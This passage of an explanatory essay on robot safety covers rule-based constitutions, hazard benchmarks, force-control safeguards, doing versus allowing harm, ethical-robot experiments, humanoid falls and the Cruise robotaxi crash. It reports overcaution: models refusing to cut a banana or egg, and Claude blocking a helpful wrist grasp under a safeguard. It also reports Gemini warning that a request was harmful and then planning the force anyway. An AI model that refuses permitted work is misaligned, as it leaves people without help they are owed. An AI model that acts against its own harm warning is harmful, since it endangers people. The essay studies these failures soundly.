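| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. Under an ordinary prompt, the best of these constitutions beats no constitution by only about four points. Even this comparison is not quite fair to the model without rules, because the question about desirability is more ambiguous, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge.

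The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% with the ordinary prompt. With about 1,140 labels, chance could shift any score by roughly two points either way, so the difference between those three words and 300,000 characters of rules may be noise. The researchers suggest that a short constitution's high score may mostly reflect the underlying model. This seems right, because the phrase contains almost no information about hazards such as chainsaws or wet floors.

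Long constitutions help when something has corrupted the model's values, because a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" keeps its meaning even if the model has confused good with bad, while "do no harm" depends on the model's idea of harm. But more amendments are not always better. Five rounds of amendment raised one set of 32 generated rules from an average of 68.7% to 80.6%, while ten rounds lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

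Rules can also cause mistakes. In a live test over a video call, the model correctly allowed a knife to cut a banana and objected when a hand lay on the board instead. On another occasion, it refused to cut the banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also refused to cut an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers count the egg as a moral disagreement, not an error, but someone who wants to cook the egg may disagree.

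### Testing with science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) draws its questions from 824 works, mostly films, television and novels, in which a machine makes an important decision. A language model recalled each scene and invented alternative decisions, which produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. People labelled 264 of these answers. The model's judgements matched theirs 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one, while the fictional machines' decisions matched only 21.2%.

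The last figure reflects storytelling more than robots, because a plot usually needs something to go wrong. The labels cover only cases on which people agreed, which leaves out the hardest dilemmas. The model also sometimes got the plot wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet starts a nuclear war to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself.

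The paper argues that such errors don't matter, since an invented dilemma tests a model as well as a remembered one. That is reasonable, but the benchmark mainly tests whether a model picks the decent option when the danger is obvious, as it is when a machine is about to launch nuclear missiles. A home robot will more often mean well but fail to notice a hazard such as the grape.

### Danger in pictures, bodies and time

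ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the original benchmark, addresses this problem more directly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used it to test the leading models of September 2025. Given a written description of the scene, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. The best models scored lower, at 74%, when they had to say how a given action would affect the danger.

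The models also did worse when they had to see the danger for themselves. On short generated videos, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27% lower than on text and GPT-5's was 40% lower, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell much less. Someone who writes a scenario such as "a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth" has already done part of the robot's work by picking the one important detail out of the whole room.

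In the hardest part, which concerned the robot's own body, each model received a constraint, such as a 10 kg limit per arm, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had particular trouble with the shape and type of the gripper. A model may correctly identify a falling pot as a danger to people but fail to detect that the robot's gripper can't hold that pot.

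Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. A pan that slides off a 90 cm counter hits the floor after about 0.43 seconds, so a robot that acts half a second late can't protect a child standing underneath.

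The models have improved since then. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to another model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following physical constraints and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and had it resume work once the area was clear. In a separate test, it had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and was still off by an average of 0.96 seconds.

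The company introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. This is much closer to what a robot has to do than answering a multiple-choice question, but Google DeepMind designed both the test and the model. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that the benchmark checks a model's behaviour under test conditions and doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. That criticism is correct, although the proposal promotes its own certification scheme.

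### Adding the First Law to a force controller

Recognising danger only helps if it changes what the robot does, and the change may also prevent useful actions. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, tested this with three vision-language models that calculate how hard a robot arm should push, pull or twist. They gave the models pictures of a person and three harmful requests (to break a wrist, stab a man and strangle a neck) and three helpful ones (to set a dislocated wrist, make a surgical incision and massage a neck). In half of the 1,800 trials, they added Asimov's First Law to the prompt and told the model to stop if it might be violating that law.

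A response counted as harmful or helpful if the planned force was above a small threshold. With the First Law in the prompt, harmful plans fell from 53% to 19%, and helpful plans fell from 50% to 38%. A second experiment, with 360 trials, covered only how firmly a gripper should hold a wrist or neck. The safeguard cut harmful grasps from 67% to 1.7%, but it also cut helpful grasps from 91% to 45%.

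The models behind these averages differed widely. In the first experiment, the safeguard cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's harmful plans from 20% to zero. In the second, Claude produced no harmful grasps even without the safeguard. With it, Claude stopped producing helpful grasps, including when asked to check a swollen wrist for a fracture, so the First Law blocked help there without preventing any harm. GPT-4.1 Mini kept all its helpful grasps in the second experiment, while its harmful ones fell from 100% to at most about 5%. Xie and colleagues conclude that safeguards may impede useful abilities, but the result for GPT-4.1 Mini suggests that this loss is not inevitable.

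The wording of the safeguard probably explains part of the loss. Under it, the models had to stop if they *might* violate the law, and nobody can set a dislocated wrist without some chance of hurting the patient. The First Law also forbids harm through inaction, which would favour treating the wrist, but the instruction to stop makes no exception for this.

Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes recognised a request as harmful and then calculated a force for it anyway. In the first experiment, a force calculation followed 42% of the three models' warnings about harmful requests, and Gemini produced every one of these calculations. A benchmark that scored only the warning would have marked these responses as correct.

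No robot touched anyone in these experiments. "Helpful" meant only that the model proposed enough force, so a plan to set a wrist with the wrong force would also have counted. The figures show how willing the models were to act, but they are weak evidence of whether a patient would have been better off.

### Catalogue or learned judgement

There seems to be no published test that compares a harm ontology with a vision-language model on the same scenes, so any comparison is partly guesswork. The learned models almost certainly cover more dangers. Their training text covers dangers such as nut allergies, wet floors and mandoline slicers, and a team of analysts would need years to enter them all by hand. Cataloguing features instead of objects narrows the gap, as does having a language model help the analysts, but a robot that relies on the catalogue still cannot recognise a danger missing from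 it.

The catalogue's results are easier to explain than a vision-language model's. If a robot refuses to put grapes on the coffee table, an engineer can follow the links from the grape's size to the girl's airway and correct whichever one is wrong. A vision-language model can also give reasons and even cite a numbered rule, as it did with the banana. This can help engineers find a bad rule, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

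The two approaches also fail differently. A missing link in a catalogue causes the same failure every time until somebody fixes it. The models in the force study alternated between detecting harm and ignoring the safeguard altogether, which makes their failures harder to reproduce and fix. It would make sense for a home robot to use a catalogue for common and severe dangers, such as choking, scalding and poisoning, and a learned model for everything else. The catalogue would still depend on machine learning, because the vision system that feeds it is usually a learned model.

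### From a score to a moving robot

A robot in a kitchen has to check, many times a minute, whether its next movement is undesirable, without being prompted about each scene as it would be in a benchmark. Most of these checks find nothing wrong.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day. If 10 of those movements were dangerous, a safety check that was right 99% of the time for dangerous and safe movements alike would miss a dangerous one about once every ten days and block about 100 harmless ones every day. At 90% accuracy, which is closer to the benchmark results, it would miss one dangerous movement a day and block 999 harmless ones, and the robot's owner would probably switch the check off within a week.

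A robot can also make the right decision and carry it out unsafely. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey, notes that a decision that makes sense in words can still be unsafe when the outcome depends on geometry and dynamics. A model would be right to approve the instruction "Hand Grandfather his tea", but whether anyone gets scalded depends on how far the robot tilts the mug and whether its arm passes over the girl's head on the way.

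Google DeepMind does not claim that its models can do this job alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a robot's ability to stop when people approach as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company combines semantic safeguards with physical and operational ones, and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. For the robot with the tea, another layer could be a limit on speed and force that applies even if the model fails to notice the girl.

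## Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A care robot that backs into an old man and knocks him over has caused his injury. If he trips on a rug while the robot stands idle beside him with a free arm, it has allowed the injury but not caused it. Philosophers call this the distinction between *doing* and *allowing* harm. Most people give it some moral weight. Pushing a stranger into a river seems worse than failing to throw him a rope, even if he drowns either way. Hutler and colleagues include this distinction in their account of nonmaleficence, which gives more weight to harm a robot causes through an active choice than to harm it lets happen.

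Whether a robot does harm or allows it doesn't depend on whether its motors are running. A robot that has rolled onto a woman's foot harms her by standing still. A robot that has lifted a man halfway out of his chair can drop him by cutting the power to its arms, so an emergency stop can cause harm. In both cases the robot seems to do harm rather than allow it, because its earlier movement put the person in danger.

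### Whether the inaction clause has a limit

Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to allow harm "through inaction". A common worry about this clause is that it never lets the robot get on with its work. The argument has three premises:

1. At any moment, someone somewhere is coming to harm.
2. A capable robot could often prevent some of that harm.
3. The First Law ranks preventing harm above every order and task.

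A hospital delivery robot that obeyed the law would therefore stop delivering linen and look for patients who were about to fall.

The inaction clause of Asimov's First Law covers any human being, however far away, and someone is always coming to harm. Asimov widened the clause further in 1985 by adding a Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to let *humanity* come to harm through inaction. Sermanet and colleagues include the Zeroth Law among their robot constitutions.

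A humanoid with two good hands and an internet connection could do a great deal to help a stranger in another city, while a robot lawnmower could do very little, so the clause would disrupt the most useful robots most. Not knowing of anyone in danger would only partly excuse a robot, because it could go and look.

If a robot could have been across town to catch a person who fell there, its presence would have prevented the fall. To argue that the fall didn't happen *through* the robot's inaction, we would have to deny that its absence was a cause, on the grounds that nobody expected it to be there. But the First Law includes nothing about what people may expect of a robot.

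The argument depends mostly on the ranking of the laws. Suppose a patient has a one in 1,000 chance of falling in any given hour, and a robot at his bedside would always catch him. In 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the robot would prevent one fall on average and miss six weeks of deliveries. The hospital might decide that this isn't worthwhile, but the First Law doesn't allow the comparison, because no order can outweigh a harm. A robot delivering medicines could sometimes justify carrying on, since abandoning its round would also harm patients, but a robot delivering clean linen rarely could.

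The argument therefore works against the clause as Asimov wrote it, at least for capable robots. It fails if the robot may weigh a small chance of preventing harm against its other work, or if it has to protect only some people.

### A robot without the clause

In the story "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), Asimov explored what happens when the First Law's clause about inaction is missing. Scientists at an asteroid base sometimes work in radiation that people can tolerate for a while but that destroys a robot almost immediately. The base's robots kept trying to "rescue" them, so the base got special robots whose First Law says only that no robot may injure a human being.

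One of the scientists loses his temper and tells a modified robot to get lost. The robot takes the order literally and hides among 62 robots that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, explains that they have to find it because a modified robot could hold a heavy weight above a man and let go, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight again. Letting go would not injure him. But once the weight was falling, the robot could choose not to catch it, because it would then play no active part in the injury.

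In Calvin's example, the killing consists of an act that is harmless when the robot performs it and an omission that the shortened law permits. A rule that judged whole plans would stop a robot from dropping the weight intending to let it land, but not one that planned to catch the weight and then changed its plan. To close this gap, designers would have to restore part of the clause by requiring the robot to prevent harm from any danger it creates. A kitchen robot that puts a pan of oil on the stove would then have to turn the stove off.

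This duty is much narrower than Asimov's and would let the scientists at the base do their work. But it is arguably too narrow, because a robot could still let a weight fall on someone if a person had dropped it.

### The sphere of responsibility

Hutler and colleagues propose a duty to prevent harm that is narrower than the one in Asimov's clause. They argue that "do no harm" has no definite meaning for a robot until someone describes its *sphere of responsibility*, the set of harms that people expect it to avoid or prevent. The sphere depends on the robot's task, its abilities and what it can perceive. The robot must either avoid a harm inside the sphere or call for human attention.

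The robot's sphere of responsibility also includes only harms that are reasonably foreseeable. Hutler and colleagues cite a 1928 American case in which the court held that a railway was not liable for a woman's injuries after an unmarked box of fireworks fell and exploded at a station. The comparison with law is limited, because what they call "robot responsibility" covers only which harms count as the robot's. It doesn't imply that anyone could sensibly blame the robot or expect an apology from it.

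A robot that cannot prevent a harm may still have to respond to it. In one example, a care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but if it can perceive the fall, perhaps by hearing a cry, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance.

If the sphere depended only on the abilities a robot happens to have, a manufacturer could easily avoid responsibility by leaving out sensors. A robot without a microphone cannot hear the cry, so the fall would be outside its sphere. It would be better to start from the task. A robot sold to look after someone in a two-storey house should be able to detect a fall on either floor, and if it can't, the manufacturer should be held responsible.

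In another case, a surgical robot fails to remove a sponge from a patient, who then gets an infection. Hutler and colleagues say that this omission caused the infection, because the robot had taken on a task and did not complete it. A cleaning robot in the corridor didn't remove the sponge either, but nobody would call it a cause, because removing the sponge was not its task.

Tasks probably have this effect because other people rely on the robot to do them. Without the robot, a nurse would have counted the sponges and noticed that one was missing, but she didn't count them because that was now the robot's job. The patient is worse off than if the hospital had never used the robot, so the robot's omission counts as a harm even on the simple counterfactual account.

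A fall alarm can cause harm in the same way. Suppose a son used to phone his mother every evening but stopped when she got a robot that detects falls. If the robot misses a fall and she lies on the floor all night, she is worse off than if she had never owned it. If nobody had ever phoned her, the robot would have failed at its task but left her no worse off than she would have been without it. Hutler and colleagues claim only that failing to complete a task *arguably* causes harm in some cases, which seems about right.

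Hutler and colleagues' example of a young child about to swallow a small object is harder to fit into the theory. The robot did not put the object there, and its job may be unrelated, such as folding laundry. Yet they hold that nonmaleficence may require it to intervene. (They are more doubtful about risks that a competent adult chooses to take.) Rescuing the child would normally be a matter of beneficence, so their principle is closer to a limited version of Asimov's First Law than their criticism of Asimov suggests.

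It is sensible for a laundry robot to take a button away from a toddler who might choke on it, or to shout for help if it can't do so safely, and most parents would want it to. The robot's responsibilities therefore can't be limited to its task. A workable version might make the robot fully responsible for its task and add a smaller duty to give emergency help to people nearby when the danger is serious and helping is easy.

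### The medicine and the wounded soldier

These two duties can conflict. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led a project for the US Office of Naval Research on robots that make moral decisions. GCN's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* describes one of his scenarios, in which an army robot taking urgently needed medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded soldier. The robot must decide whether to drop its cargo and carry him instead.

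Asimov's First Law doesn't settle the choice, because someone may come to harm through the robot's inaction whether it helps the soldier or completes the delivery. The sphere of responsibility helps a little more. The hospital patients are part of the robot's task, and their doctors may have made no other arrangements because they expect the delivery. But the soldier has a claim to emergency help, and perhaps only the robot knows where he is.

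Suppose carrying the soldier would delay the medicine by 40 minutes. If three patients will die without it in the next half hour, the robot should probably keep going. If the delivery is routine restocking, the robot should stop. In either case it can radio his position, which would barely delay the delivery.

Scheutz shows in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that a list of forbidden actions would not settle such cases. Suppose the robot always takes the best action that is not on the list. If the list covers everything the robot could do, the robot does nothing. But doing nothing can also be wrong, so the designer adds it to the list. In some situations every option is now forbidden, so the rule selects none of them and the robot still does nothing.

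The designer could break the deadlock by having the robot choose the option with the highest utility. However, Scheutz points out that the robot's utility function may not reflect how serious each moral violation is. A robot whose utility function heavily penalizes energy use might call for help and wait beside a badly wounded man because carrying him would use too much power. Gathering more information before deciding can also be dangerous. In another of his examples, a military vehicle is carrying wounded people when missing soldiers call it from behind enemy lines. A detour to see how strong the enemy is would put its passengers at risk.

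### Experiments with a hole in the floor

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a simple version of the First Law on real e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck was called A, after Asimov, and a second, called H, played the human. The danger was a virtual hole, a 60 cm square that only A could detect. Every half second, A could use a simulation of itself and its surroundings to try out about 30 possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead, and score how dangerous each would be for A and for H.

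The paper explains the scoring with four moves, where 0 is safe and 10 is fatal:

| The robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

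If every move leaves the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human, which here means colliding with her. A collision that the robot causes scores 4 and a fall that it allows scores 10, with no extra penalty for causing harm rather than allowing it. Treating the two alike is reasonable when a bump keeps someone out of a hole, but it would be much more controversial if the bump injured a bystander.

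On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H headed for the hole, A moved to intercept it, and H's own collision avoidance turned it away every time. The team then added a third robot, H2, so that two "humans" headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that A rescued one robot in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

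According to Winfield, A had enough time to rescue one robot even in the runs where it rescued neither. It would start towards one, detect the danger to the other, turn around and reach neither in time. Its program recalculated the dangers every half second without taking its earlier choice into account. Many of the successes were due to chance, because small differences in starting time or position sometimes led A to detect one danger first and set off before it detected the other.

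Winfield and colleagues did not add a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is fair for an experiment but overcautious as advice to designers. Whom to rescue is a serious ethical question when the people or their dangers differ, but H and H2 and their dangers were practically identical, and either choice was better than hesitating. A saved 22 of the 66 endangered robots. If it had picked one at random in each run and stuck with it, it would have saved at least 33, assuming there was always time to save one. Asimov had the same idea, as a reader commented under Winfield's post. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces two equally bad outcomes chooses at random and doesn't reconsider.

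These experiments show that the rule can work in a very simple world. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulation, and H always turned away when A came close, which a toddler might not do.

### Later versions

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the scenario as a simulation on a grid of five by five squares, so that software could check every possible run. They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human. They did prove something weaker. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she does not fall in:

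$$\text{danger}(h)\wedge\text{path}(h)\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{falls}(h)$$

This is close to a logical statement of a sphere of responsibility, since it covers only the harms that the robot can detect and reach. It held for both humans partly because, whenever both were in danger at once, the hole happened to block the robot's way to one of them, so the robot never had to choose.

Dennis and colleagues also had the program add up the dangers to all the humans. Using the scores in the table, the program would make the robot collide with two people (4 + 4 = 8) to keep a third from falling (10). Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it might object, especially if the two people were in no danger before.

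In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the experiment to humanoid NAO robots and added orders. In one test, the "human" told the robot to go to one place and then walked towards a dangerous spot elsewhere. The robot stopped the human first and then carried out the order. It could resume its task because the program treated the human as endangered only if she was going to end up close to the dangerous spot, within about 36 cm as calculated from the paper's formula.

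Such thresholds are a crude but effective way to address the worry that the inaction clause has no limit. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses a similar scenario and ranks tasks under the First Law by how far they keep the human from danger. Without a threshold, an extra centimetre of distance would take priority over any human order.

The NAO program also required the best option to score at least 0.2 points higher than the next best, so that the robot wouldn't keep switching over tiny differences. This might reduce the hesitation in the e-puck experiment, but Vanderelst and Winfield tested their robot with only one proxy human. If two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would score 0.2 points higher than the other, so the robot would still need some way to choose between them.

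### Whom people blame for doing nothing

Engineers can choose how a robot weighs acting against not acting, but the public may judge the result by a different standard. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz asked people online about a train that has lost its brakes in a coal mine and is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants read what the repairman or robot did and used a slider to rate how much blame the decision deserved.

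In a third experiment, the choice was whether to open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the tracks, which would slow the train. The average blame in the first and third experiments was as follows:

| Who decides | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|
| Human (experiment 1) | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical-looking robot (experiment 1) | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Human, text only (experiment 3) | 53.0 | 22.3 |
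| Robot, text only (experiment 3) | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Human, with picture (experiment 3) | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical-looking robot, with picture (experiment 3) | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the human much more for acting than for standing by. They blamed the robot about equally for both, or slightly more for standing by. When the picture showed a humanoid robot, the pattern of blame was similar to the one for the human.

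The evidence for this asymmetry is modest. The figures from the first experiment are for a neutral description of the choice, and the difference disappeared when the wording emphasised the single miner. The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not replicate the result, and people blamed the mechanical robot, like the human, more for acting than for not acting. In the third, the difference between human and robot was of borderline statistical significance. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of robot is weaker still, so a designer shouldn't conclude that giving a robot a face will change how people judge its decisions.

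Other studies report broadly similar results. *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* reports that people considered it more permissible for artificial agents to sacrifice one person than to do nothing. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared participants in the United States and Japan and described the two groups' blame judgements as parallel.

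One possible explanation is that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites this conclusion from a set of more than 80 experiments. People may therefore feel some sympathy for a repairman who can't bring himself to kill the one miner, but judge a robot that does nothing by the four deaths it allowed. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) suggest another explanation, based on decisions about a lethal military strike. A soldier can justify his decision by pointing to his commanders, for example, but people are less likely to see a machine as part of such a social structure, so they don't give it the justifications that the structure provides.

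In these dilemmas, acting also always saves more people, so participants may want robots to save the larger number, whether or not that requires acting. *Innocence over utilitarianism* separates the number saved from the choice to act by removing the option of doing nothing. In its rescue dilemma, a robot can save either one innocent accident victim or two people who caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim, so they don't simply want robots to save as many people as possible.

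Between 23% and 36% of Malle and Scheutz's participants, depending on the experiment, also explicitly rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent. In the group's earlier studies, some of those who refused held the programmers responsible instead. If a robot did nothing while someone got hurt, such people would presumably want to know who decided which dangers it should respond to.

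## When stopping is not safe

A machine's *safe state* is the condition it enters when something goes wrong. For most machines, this means standing still with the power off. A worker can trigger it with the red emergency-stop button, and safety circuits trigger it automatically if, for example, someone opens a gate.

Cutting the power works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. The floor carries the arm's weight, and the joints usually have spring-loaded brakes that close when the current stops. The arm stays where it was, and its motors can't push anyone. A cut cable or failed power supply has the same effect as pressing the stop button. The main exception is an arm that has pinned someone's hand to a table, because the locked brakes keep the hand trapped until somebody releases them.

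Switching off a robot is safe as long as it needs no power to stay upright and nobody depends on what it does next. A walking robot can fall when its power is cut, and a patient whom a robot is holding in the air still needs to be lowered safely.

### Robots that fall over

A table is *statically stable*, meaning it stays upright on its own. A humanoid is *dynamically stable*, meaning its motors have to constantly correct its posture to keep it upright. If the power goes off, its knees and ankles fold, even when it is standing on both feet.

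Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a humanoid called Digit, discovered that a safety device can itself cause a fall. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed. The company later moved the safety controller on board and added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down. (A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.)

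The energy of a fall depends on the robot's mass $m$, the strength of gravity $g$ and the height $h$ by which its centre of mass drops. For an 80 kg robot and a drop of 0.8 m:

$$E=mgh=80\times 9.81\times 0.8\approx 630\ \text{joules}$$

This is about 400 times the energy that industrial contact limits allow a robot arm to transfer to a worker's chest. Digit 5, the newest model, weighs 128.8 kg according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026), and would release about 1,010 joules in the same drop.

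The energy released is a good reason to keep people away from a falling robot, but it doesn't determine whether someone will be injured. A man of the same weight who trips releases about as much energy, and he may only be bruised or he may break his hip. If the robot misses everyone, the floor and its own frame absorb all the energy. If a person absorbed all of it over 5 cm, the average force would be about 12,600 N, roughly three times what breaks the frontal bone of the skull. The average force would be a tenth as large if the person absorbed the same energy over 50 cm.

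The energy is also spread unevenly over the robot. If a robot 1.8 m tall topples like a stiff pole, its head lands at almost 7 m/s while its ankles hardly move. The figure doesn't include what happens after the fall. An 80 kg robot lying on someone presses down with up to 785 N, about seven times the clamping limit for the abdomen.

### Collapsing, kneeling and wheels

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Its founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A stiff robot 1.8 m tall could hit someone anywhere in a circle of about 10 square metres when it falls. Folding up within half a metre of its feet would reduce that area to less than one square metre, but a patient holding the robot's arm would still be inside it. The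 robot also needs some working joints to fold up in a controlled way, and a complete loss of power could disable them all.

Digit 5 is designed to prepare for a fall before anything fails. When it detects a person, it can stand still or back away, and if the person comes very close, it squats or sits down. This lowers its centre of mass while the motors still work. If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot could fall 0.8 m and sitting has already lowered it by 0.5 m, a fall through the remaining 0.3 m releases only about 235 joules.

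This helps only if the robot detects the person in time. So far, the evidence that it does comes from the manufacturer. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer says the company is still building its safety case. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models had to stay behind physical barriers. Those hours therefore provide little evidence of how safe Digit 5 is beside a person.

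The Californian company Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base. Its co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall". This is believable on a flat floor with a modest load, but any wheeled robot can tip if it reaches too far. If a 100 kg robot's wheels extend 30 cm in front of its centre of mass, it tips when it holds more than about 33 kg at 1.2 m in front of its centre of mass. For a robot that doesn't have to climb stairs, wheels seem the best of these solutions, because they keep it upright without detecting anyone or needing any power.

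### A standard for balancing robots

ISO's planned stability standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". The draft defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition doesn't mention the number of legs, so it includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

BSI says the existing standards leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't apply in factories. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, points out that humanoids combine features of nearly every existing category, so separate standards bodies could easily write conflicting rules for them.

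Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. She called the 36-month schedule, which puts publication around May 2028, fast for a standard. In September 2026 the draft was still under committee review, and ISO's member countries have not yet voted on it.

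ISO 25785-1 will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, although a remote-controlled humanoid can fall just as hard. For homes, the draft refers manufacturers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Compliance with ISO 25785-1 is therefore not evidence that a humanoid is safe in a home with a toddler.

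### The Cruise collision

A car doesn't fall over when it stops, but its choice of where to stop can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

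The woman was crossing against a red light when a human-driven Nissan in the lane next to the taxi hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
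| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 6 m further on |

Exponent traced the second movement mainly to the software's mistake about where the taxi had hit the woman. The software located a collision by checking where the sensors had tracked the object just before. But the woman was so close to the car that the lidars, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane.

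The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop. One of the cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never recognised them as part of a person. The taxi stopped only because her body was obstructing a wheel, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Without that, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

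Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. The taxi did what its designers had planned for a side impact, but the plan was disastrous for someone under the car. Cruise commissioned the analysis and redacted much of it, and Koopman recommends assuming that it presents the company as favourably as possible. Exponent still concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

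The Nissan's driver caused the first injuries, but the taxi left the woman worse off by moving after it first stopped. Pulling over is still a sensible response to many accidents, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the name is too strong, because it refers to any stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk is not minimal.

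He recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote help and not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. In this case the remote operators connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short. If nobody answers, staying put is probably the better default, because other drivers can usually steer around a stopped car with flashing lights, but a person under the car can't get away.

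But staying still can also hurt someone. When the taxi finally stopped, one of its tyres was on the woman's leg. Emergency workers asked the remote operators to keep the car still until they could free her. Not moving was the safest option at that point, partly because people at the scene could see her.

### Letting go of a patient

A robot holding a patient can't make her safe just by stopping. Factory practice offers limited help here, and ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, excludes medical and healthcare robots (ISO, 2025).

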